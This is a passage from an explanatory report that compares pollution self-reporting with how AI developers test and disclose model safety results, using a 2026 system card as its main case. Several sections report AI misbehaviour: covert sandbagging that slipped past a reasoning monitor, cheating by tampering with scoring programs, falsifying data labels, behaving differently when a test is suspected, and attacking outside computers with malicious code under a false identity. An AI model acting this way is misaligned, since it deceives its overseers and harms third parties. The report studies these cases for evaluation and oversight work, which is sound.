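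A government can also switch off its monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped recording on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, collected 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, the paper found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Some of these gaps could be unintentional, since equipment may break down more often in heat or smoke, but whatever the reason, a monitor that misses the worst days will make the air look too clean.

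Having outsiders run the monitors doesn't necessarily solve this. China's central government transferred air monitoring stations from local governments to private firms that it chose. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then bought more from the firms monitoring them. The chance that a firm won such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, the stations reported 6% less fine-particle pollution, while satellite measurements showed no change.

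### Cost, detection limits, small plants and trade secrets

Companies have long argued that measuring all their emissions would cost too much, and when Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, the monitoring technology was often impractical. Scott Throwe, a former senior member of EPA's enforcement staff, told ProPublica that monitoring is now far more feasible but still rare. All 29 environmental experts ProPublica interviewed on the question wanted EPA to make more facilities monitor their emissions. For facilities that can't, Throwe suggested that EPA stop accepting emission factors it knows to be unreliable and reconsider how often companies can revise their forms.

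Some chemicals are dangerous at concentrations too low for affordable instruments to detect. The refinery rule partly avoids this problem by using benzene as a stand-in for the other toxic chemicals refineries emit. This is reasonable when the chemicals leak from the same equipment, but benzene monitors would be useless at a plant that sterilizes medical devices with ethylene oxide. In 2024 EPA extended fence-line monitoring to 218 chemical plants and up to six chemicals, including ethylene oxide, with a planned start in June 2026. The Environmental Defense Fund says the Trump administration has since attacked such requirements.

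The refiners' trade group objects that fence-line data is not intended "as a measure of community exposure or health risk", according to Argus Media's *Report finds benzene escaping US refineries*. That is true, because benzene thins out as it travels and a neighborhood may have several sources nearby, but it's no reason to doubt the readings as a check on the refinery.

The burden on small plants is a more serious problem, since a fixed cost is a larger share of a small company's budget. The Gujarat experiment is fairly reassuring, because every plant in it had less than about $2 million in capital. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including new pollution controls, and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions. The plants didn't pay for the audits because the researchers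 had raised the money, so a permanent program would need a tax or fee to fill the central fund.

Random checks can keep the total cost down. If EPA had engineers audit one form at each of 800 randomly chosen facilities a year, a plant's chance of a visit would be about one in 26, and no plant could be sure of avoiding one. The audits would also give the inventory a credible error rate, which it has lacked since the early site surveys. If 29% of the 800 forms contained mistakes, the true rate would probably be within about 3 percentage points of that, as long as facilities couldn't refuse to take part.

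Companies may also fear that competitors will learn their production volumes or recipes from published figures on chemical use. A government can reduce this risk by letting its engineers see in confidence how a company calculated its releases, and publishing only the amount released. Neighbors then have to trust the engineers, but that is still better than the federal system, in which usually nobody outside the company looks at the calculation.

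### Which feature did the work?

| Remedy | What it checks | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's review | The facility's calculation | State engineers' time | One well-documented case |
| Massachusetts's use reports | Whether the quantities add up | Extra reporting and planning | Plausible, but no direct test |
| Fence-line monitoring | Benzene in the air at the boundary | Sampling and repairs | Levels halved, with no comparison group |
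| Gujarat's new audits | The auditor's readings | About $1,300 per plant | A randomized experiment |

Oregon got a credible figure for the chromium at Boeing's plant without taking its own measurements, because it had access to the company's worksheet and stack tests. Massachusetts also relies on access, but gives outsiders the quantities instead of the full worksheet. Both approaches are good at catching carelessness but much weaker against a company that falsifies its records.

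At the refineries, measurement made the data more accurate because it can detect leaks that are missing from the worksheets. Refineries run the samplers and submit the results themselves, so the check isn't independent. That matters less when the readings are public and follow a standard method, but the missing data and Valero's subtractions show where a company can still influence the result.

In Gujarat, pollution audits became more accurate because the auditors were more independent. Auditors could enter the plant and take measurements under both the old and new systems, and some of the same audit firms worked under both. The new system changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their readings. The Chinese contracts suggest that the repeat readings were important, since a company or local government that can't choose its checker may still find a way to reward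 it.

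## How are AI developers' own test results produced and checked?

AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, and they usually choose the outside testers who run the rest, much as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to trace a safety result from the initial concern to the published conclusion. It reports both measurements, such as the share of biology questions Astra answered correctly, and judgments, such as whether Astra has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI has much more freedom in making the judgments.

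### From a threat to a score

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It sets two levels of danger, High and the more severe Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

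Nobody can safely test the first of these by asking novices to make a weapon, so OpenAI has to guess what would stop them. It hypothesizes that the main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment goes wrong, so it relies heavily on four tests of that skill. If the main obstacle is something else, such as getting the materials, the scores could be accurate and still be a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI also uses its biology tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, so none of the four tests directly measures help with making them.

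The developer then has to decide which version of the model to test. It can use the version that customers will get, which refuses some dangerous requests, or a "helpful-only" version that doesn't. It can also switch off the separate filters that block harmful answers. These choices can greatly change the results. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of how to exploit a security flaw. In a less restricted configuration for vetted security workers, it completed 92%. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that Astra lacked this ability.

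The next step is elicitation, in which the tester uses prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. When OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could break into well-protected software, they gave it web access, debugging tools and up to 64 additional AI agents to share the work. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers missed.

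Astra's scores on the four laboratory tests were:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab methods) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab methods) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

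Three of the thresholds are roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. The TroubleshootingBench threshold is based on 12 people, so it depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores, and testing 12 different people could easily have changed it by several points. The 80% threshold for tacit knowledge is how often the experts' most common answer was right.

The last column matters because Astra refused to answer some questions, or answered them only in part. On the tacit-knowledge test, the gap between the two scores implies that this happened on 16 of the 60 questions. Astra got 38 right and six wrong. There are at least three ways to turn this into a score:

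- Refusals count as wrong: 38 ÷ 60 = 63%
- Refusals are left out: 38 ÷ 44 = 86%
- Refusals count as right: 54 ÷ 60 = 90%

The 80% threshold lies between the first and second scores, so whether Astra crosses it depends only on the scoring rule. OpenAI uses the third rule, which is the most cautious. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before its release, uses the second. Under OpenAI's rule, a model can get a higher danger score simply by refusing more often. OpenAI says this explains most of Astra's very large jumps on some tests, so they shouldn't be read as jumps in ability.

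Scoring rules can even change which model comes out ahead. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, long answers tend to collect more points because they cover more of the items on the grader's list. OpenAI corrects for this with a formula:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (average length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-5.5, an older model, had a raw score of 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, which the formula lowers to 56.5. Astra had a raw score of 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760 characters, which the formula raises to 58.3. The adjustment therefore moves Astra ahead of GPT-5.5. It seems reasonable, and OpenAI publishes both sets of scores, but for a reader who saw only one set, the ranking would depend on OpenAI's choice of formula.

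### From a score to a verdict

Astra passed the threshold on three of the four laboratory tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't give a rule for how many tests a model has to pass. It thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that current models score too well for the results to show differences between them, and it is considering retiring both.

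For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction. On three of them, it writes that setting a threshold "is difficult", and it settled on preliminary figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. These are the best scores it reports for Astra, including those of a helpful-only version where it gives them:

| Test | Threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|
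| Which altered virus shells will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which mammals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

If OpenAI had set the first threshold at 0.5, Astra would have crossed it, and so would the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.529. The other three results are well short of their thresholds, so small changes to the thresholds wouldn't change the verdict that Astra isn't Critical in biology. It is much harder to know whether these tests measure the danger at all, because none of them requires the model to design anything harmful, and OpenAI calls them proxies.

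An older test that OpenAI is retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, but it wasn't told that only one would. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20% for picking one protein at random. Astra's score presumably reflects its approach to the task more than its knowledge of proteins. The test could also produce scores that were too high, because some earlier versions of Astra had worked out that there was only one right answer from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true".

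OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. Part of the evidence came from tests in which staff had Astra attack real software without hints. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts discovered that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

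Irregular, an outside security lab, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two tests used different targets, so both results could be right. OpenAI published the more alarming verdict, although its policy then required stronger safeguards even for its own staff's use of the model. Developers therefore don't always favor the more reassuring judgment.

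The third verdict is the hardest to check. Astra diagnosed 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) from OpenAI's research experiments, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold in its discussion of the result, so readers can't tell from that discussion whether Astra missed it by one bug or by eight.

Developers also rely on judgments about earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). Anthropic found no new properties of concern in Opus 5. This sensibly avoids repeating work, but if the judgment about Fable 5 was wrong, the one about Opus 5 may be wrong for the same reason.

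Developers can also change the thresholds they judge test results against. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects to a change in Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors", but now covers only those that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz points out that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet, and that Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy document but as a clarification in its system card. He is right that "clarification" is a poor word for it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a model could now stay under the threshold with test results that would previously have put it over.

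### How far the method moves the answer

The largest differences come from tests of general ability, which more people run. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published that score and a lower one on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game.

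Both results came from an outsider, and OpenAI chose which one to advertise. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. But the higher score would be more relevant in a test for dangerous abilities, because a criminal or a hostile government could also build better tools around the model. A developer that tested only with standard software would have missed more than a third of what Astra could do.

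METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. These results also come from outside the developer, and METR did not consider them robust.

A model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can depend on how testers count cheating. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that would take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20, perhaps by tampering with the scoring program, and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon would be below 20 hours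 in the first case, exactly 20 hours in the second, and above 20 hours in the third. METR also has too few very long tasks to measure long time horizons precisely, so a modest change in the success rate can greatly change the estimate.

It isn't obvious which count is right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task if the shortcut hadn't been there. And in a test of hacking ability, breaking into the scoring program arguably demonstrates the skill being tested.

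Sometimes the test itself is faulty. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used test of programming ability, were faulty. Unlike the ARC and METR results, this estimate comes from a developer. If the faulty tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and a model that scored 56% would have solved about 80% of the valid tasks. If they accept wrong solutions, the published scores are too high. OpenAI has the expertise to find such faults, but it has a commercial interest in which tests people trust, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the audit.

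A model may also have seen the answers during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling and using a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, which is much stronger evidence of ability than the perfect score.

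Small revisions to a test can shift its results. OpenAI's original system card reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test on the same model, and the rate was 7.3%.

### When the model suspects a test

AI models increasingly notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception by AI models, read the reasoning Astra wrote before answering. At the highest effort setting, 50.6% of samples mentioned that Astra might be in a test. Apollo saw very little misbehavior. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that such low rates aren't substantial evidence either way, because Astra often suspected a test and Apollo had little time.

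A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide the sandbagging, a monitoring program that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had sandbagged, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra sandbagged covertly, the company would probably be "unable to catch it reliably".

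Astra sandbagged because OpenAI told it to, and there's no evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities used to mean that the model couldn't do the task or that the tester hadn't tried hard enough. Now it could also mean that the model held back, and OpenAI's monitors might not be able to tell the difference.

### What reviewers found in the documents

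Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three developers' reports on their tests for chemical and biological dangers against a checklist called STREAM. The checklist covers what a reader needs to judge a test, such as the number of questions, the scoring method and how well human experts do. The reports, all from spring 2025, were for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They invited each company to object before they finalized the grades.

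No report came close to meeting all the criteria for any test. Counting partly met criteria, each developer's best result was 11 of 20 for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind. (The totals vary because some criteria didn't apply to every test.) Combining the best practice from all three would meet 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but only eight fully.

Reed and colleagues found seven criteria that none of the reports met. No developer gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what result would have changed its conclusion. The lack of a full description of elicitation is probably the most serious of these omissions, because without one an outsider can't repeat a test or judge how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

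A missing comparison can also change what a result appears to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see only that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which makes Gemini look better in that comparison than it should.

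The review has limits. The STREAM checklist appeared after the three reports, so the developers couldn't have followed it, and its lead author, McCaslin, also co-wrote the review. The review also measures how fully a developer describes a test, not whether the result is right, so a bad test could still do well if it was fully described.

Astra's system card does better on several of these points. It gives the number of questions in each laboratory test, explains most of the thresholds, and shows scores with and without refusals. But its general description of elicitation for the danger tests is still that OpenAI tried a variety of methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.)

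Reed and colleagues deliberately picked some of the most detailed reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, looked at seven developers in July 2025 and found a far wider range:

| Developer and model | Pages on dangerous abilities | Results on biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 36 | Scores, compared with people and other models |
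| OpenAI, o3 | 16 | Scores, compared with people and other models |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | Scores, mainly compared with other models |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | Tests mentioned, but no scores |
| DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 3, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 | 0 | None |

Page counts are a crude measure because they don't reflect the quality of the tests. Whether a company published any scores at all is more meaningful. Three of the seven companies had published nothing about whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and Meta had published nothing that a reader could check. These findings are more than a year old, so they don't show what the companies publish now.

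The two reviews also differ slightly on Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with some comparisons to human performance on biological and chemical tests, while Reed and colleagues found none. They may have read different versions of the company's report, since the institute used the one on a preview of the model.

### When outsiders ran the tests

Readers can notice what a report leaves out, but only another test can show that a score is misleading. SecureBio supplied the virology questions that OpenAI uses. When OpenAI tested o3 in 2025, it asked the model to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%.

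OpenAI hadn't broken any published standard, because SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out. But someone who read the original result would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems, when it was better. The easier version had probably become too easy to show the difference.

OpenAI now uses the harder version, and its result for Astra roughly agrees with SecureBio's. SecureBio reported 57.8%, excluding the questions Astra refused. OpenAI's published scores imply that Astra refused 7.3% of the questions, so excluding those would make OpenAI's result 55.78 ÷ 0.927, or about 60%. The small gap could easily come from differences between the versions of the model they tested. This is about as good a confirmation as one could expect, though it covers only one of many tests.

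Outsiders and developers disagree more when each group designs its own tests of the same behavior. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to solve very hard hacking problems. OpenAI then planted a tempting but forbidden target inside similar problems to see whether models would attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

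The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested for the same concern in a different way. It simulated difficult hacking problems in which Astra seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). For example, it wrote malicious code and tried to get it into other people's software projects under a false identity. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs.

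To its credit, OpenAI included AISI's findings in its system card. The card's summary describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's own report, published later in September, included a comparison in which Astra did worse. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's result shows that a developer can conclude little from a score of zero on a test it designed itself. OpenAI makes the same point about its planted target, and it revised the system card six days after publication to make this clearer. The result doesn't prove that OpenAI's summary is wrong, since the summary rests on many tests and this is only one. Astra also often considered the possibility that AISI's environment was simulated, and it might behave better if it thought the targets were real.

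### When developers corrected themselves

Developers correct their published results, usually in a list of changes at the front of the system card. Most of the corrections are small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changed one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally had the wrong model's name on some charts. It also said that Fable 5 did best on a test of running a simulated business at "max effort", when it had done best at the lower "high effort" setting.

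Some corrections concern the conditions of a test, which can matter more than a small change to a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally said that the model had a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of words in which a model reads and writes) in one test. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to no limit. The score may have been right, but anyone who repeated the test under the limit first stated could have got a lower one.

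The most serious of these corrections involves training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the model had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle test from the ARC Prize Foundation. In fact, the model had also trained on the public test questions. A chart in the card showed its scores on them, so the model could have seen some of the answers. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set of questions not used in training. An outsider would have struggled to discover this mistake, because only Anthropic knew what the training data contained.

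OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test incorrectly. The note explaining the change doesn't give the old scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the error had made Astra look better or worse.

These cases show that developers are willing to admit some mistakes. Outsiders can't tell how many remain, because the developer decides what to recheck and nobody else has the records needed to find the rest.

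### Who checks, and on whose terms

Governments do some of the checking. AISI tested how Astra behaved in simulated attacks and how well people could follow its written reasoning. But AISI had limited time and couldn't finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during longer tasks. In some of the long tests, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing, which could weaken any check that relies on them.

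Most of the other outside testers of Astra were private organizations that worked with OpenAI, and their access varied widely. Apollo had access for three days and could see Astra's reasoning on two of them. It couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra and an older model suspected they were being tested. SecureBio had much deeper access, including to a helpful-only version. Four private companies tried to break Astra's safeguards and, unlike ordinary users, could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. None of them found a method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways around the safeguards, which it then worked to close.

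Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. They add that when a developer gives an outsider more access, it usually does so under an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. A reader therefore often can't tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding.

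Brundage and colleagues rank outside checks on four levels, based on how much the checker has to take the company's word. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Several of these researchers work for organizations that test AI models, including Apollo and METR, so they know these arrangements firsthand but would also benefit from a larger market for audits.

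In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see training records and failed tests that a visitor with three days would miss. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them.

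So far, the law mainly addresses what developers must publish. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028.

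## What does the inventory's record suggest about AI test results?

Factories and AI developers both produce the figures by which outsiders judge them, but they do so under quite different conditions:

| Feature | Toxics Release Inventory | AI developers' test results |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reporters | More than 21,000 facilities | Roughly a dozen major developers |
| Unit | Pounds of each listed chemical per year | No common unit: percentages, hours, and verdicts such as "High" |
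| Freedom of method | Any reasonable estimate, but the facility has to use its best data | The developer largely chooses the test, the version of the model, the scoring rule and the threshold |
| Right to revise | Any year back to 1991, with a reason from a list | At any time, usually with a note in the system card |
| Who else can measure | Anyone with a monitor, though rarely well enough to check one plant | Anyone, for a released model; only testers the developer admits, for an unreleased or unsafeguarded one |
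| Incentive | A lower figure looks better, if anyone is looking | High ability sells the model and low danger reassures people |
| Maximum penalty for a false figure | $71,545 per violation, though EPA rarely penalizes wrong figures | $1 million per violation in California |

The number of developers is approximate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transparency index scored 14 of them in 2024. California's penalty for materially false statements about catastrophic risk applies only to large developers. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which is close to the inventory's standard of a reasonable estimate. It took effect in January 2026, so it has little enforcement history.

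### What probably carries over

Having to publish a figure may make a company measure something for the first time. Form R made plants add up releases that nobody had totaled, and Monsanto pledged its 90% cut before EPA had released any data. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites a similar result from finance, where disclosure rules led hedge funds to change their internal governance, which made their mandatory reports more accurate.

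The leading AI developers have less to discover this way, because they were testing their models before any law required it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the information a disclosure law would cover. Their main historical warnings are about tobacco firms, which had confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research, and ExxonMobil, whose researchers modeled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%. Both industries told the public that the science was uncertain. Publishing the research would have informed outsiders of what the companies already knew.

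The effect could be larger for developers that test less. In the 2024 index, developers scored 31% on average for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. A low score may mean only that a company doesn't publish its data, but a developer that has published no results from danger tests may never have run any. A duty to publish would make it run some or admit that it hadn't.

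A much safer inference is that a reported figure can improve without the risk falling. Paper reductions made up a substantial part of the fall in reported releases, and an AI developer can get the same effect by changing a test, a threshold or the way it counts refusals. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the same problem with disclosures about training data, where a developer could relabel or cherry-pick its datasets instead of using less sensitive data.

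Shen and colleagues also describe the opposite distortion. When US food companies had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. A developer could likewise rate every new model "High" as a precaution once the required safeguards are in place, but then readers couldn't tell from the label which models are more dangerous.

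Even an accurate test score is an incomplete measure of risk, because it leaves out how many people use the model. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one in 10,000 dangerous requests, and users send 100,000 such requests a year, so 10 succeed. If the developer then halves the failure rate but the model becomes ten times as popular, 50 requests succeed, five times as many as before, despite the better score. The inventory's totals in pounds have the same defect, since they leave out how many people are exposed to the chemicals.

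Errors in either direction can go uncorrected for years if nobody has a reason to look for them, as happened with Boeing's chromium figures. Food labels are another example. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, the labels on 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture abandoned random sampling anyway.

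Errors in AI results for prominent models should be caught sooner than errors in the inventory, because there are few developers and many researchers eager to find their mistakes. A wrong score on a popular test of a released model might last only weeks. An error in a private biology test, or in a judgment that the developer carries over from one model to the next, could last much longer. Some published results are almost certainly wrong, but the inventory is a poor guide to how long they will stay wrong.

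When the method of measurement changes, earlier and later figures can't be compared directly, as happened when pulp mills started estimating their methanol differently. AI tests change far more often than emission factors, because models improve until the tests are too easy. Suppose a developer's old model scored 60% on a test of dangerous capabilities and its new model scores 45% on a harder version. If the old model would have scored 30% on the harder version, the score has risen by half, even though the reported figures make the danger appear to have fallen.

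AI developers can usually run a new test on an old model if they have kept the model and the settings, whereas nobody can go back and measure what a mill released in 1993. Developers therefore have little excuse for publishing a trend that mixes results from two methods.

The choice of method can also determine the conclusion. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on lessons from chemical regulation, describes how US agencies once drew wildly different risk estimates from the same studies because they disagreed about how to extrapolate from the high doses given to rats to the low doses people received. The essay argues that when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how far the developer's choice of test determined that conclusion in advance. That is a fair worry, although OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is a counterexample.

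Finally, the inventory's record suggests that enforcement will catch missing reports before wrong ones. Anyone can see when a developer releases a model without a system card, but proving a score false usually requires another score to compare it with. Other disclosure laws show the same pattern. Shen and colleagues report that California's privacy agency has brought cases against data brokers for failing to register and pay a fee. By contrast, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

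If the rules are vague, it can be hard to establish even that a report is missing. When federal agencies had to publish lists of the AI they used, at most half of the agencies known to use AI published one, according to Guha and colleagues. Customs and Border Protection left out its face scanning because it refused to classify the technology as AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A released model is in one respect easier to check than a factory. An outsider can put the same question to it a thousand times, with no wind or neighboring plant to confuse the result. However, developers' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent testers, Bommasani and colleagues write. The model that customers reach also has safeguards and may have changed since the developer's own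 tests. (If the developer lets people download the model itself, they can remove the safeguards and test what is left.)

An unreleased model is much harder to check than a factory. Outsiders can sample the fumes from even a secret chemical plant, but they have nothing to sample from a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Such a model can still be dangerous. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says there is already evidence that models can cross danger thresholds in internal use before their release.

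AI developers also have more mixed incentives than factories do. A factory doesn't win customers by releasing more solvent, but a model that is good at biology is valuable to drug companies and may also be useful to a terrorist. A developer therefore has some reason to report high scores on tests of general skill. It has no such reason to report that its model lies to users or attacks other people's computers, so low figures for misbehavior deserve more suspicion than low figures for ability.

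AI developers may also have a growing stake in their test results. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, a low danger score could let a developer release a model that would otherwise be blocked, which is far more than most plants could gain from a low figure on Form R.

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a solvent evaporates at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. A plant can clean up for the day of an audit, but inspectors can get around this by visiting unannounced. Surprise may not help with a model, because the questions themselves can reveal the test. An outside tester who repeats the developer's questions could get the same misleading answers, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between two chemists.

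The closest substitute for a fence-line monitor may be a record of what AI systems do in ordinary use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers and users report harmful incidents to the government. NASA already runs a confidential reporting system of this kind for aviation. Incident reports for AI would reveal some behavior that never appears in tests, but only after it had affected someone.

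A deeper difference is that pounds are a physical quantity, while "dangerous capability" is a construct, an idea that researchers define through the tests they choose. If a plant reports 1,500 pounds and a perfect instrument would have shown 2,500, the report is wrong by 1,000. No instrument could measure dangerous capability perfectly, even in principle. Two tests could produce opposite results on whether a model helps with weapons without either containing a mistake.

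Repeating an AI test can show whether someone else gets the same score, but not whether the score measures danger. In 2023, researchers at MIT had students spend an hour with chatbots and concluded that the chatbots could help people with little training cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues then found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, which made the chatbots' answers look much less alarming. Models have improved enormously since then, so this example is a poor guide to the danger today.

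AI verdicts are therefore more like EPA's estimates of cancer risk than like its figures in pounds. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences divided such estimates into four steps: identifying the hazard, relating the dose to the harm, assessing exposure, and combining these into a statement of risk. It kept all four separate from the decision about how much risk to accept. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues for the same separation in AI, where the same company often chooses the test, sets the threshold and decides what to do about the result. Separating these steps wouldn't settle what counts as dangerous, but it would let readers tell measurements from choices.

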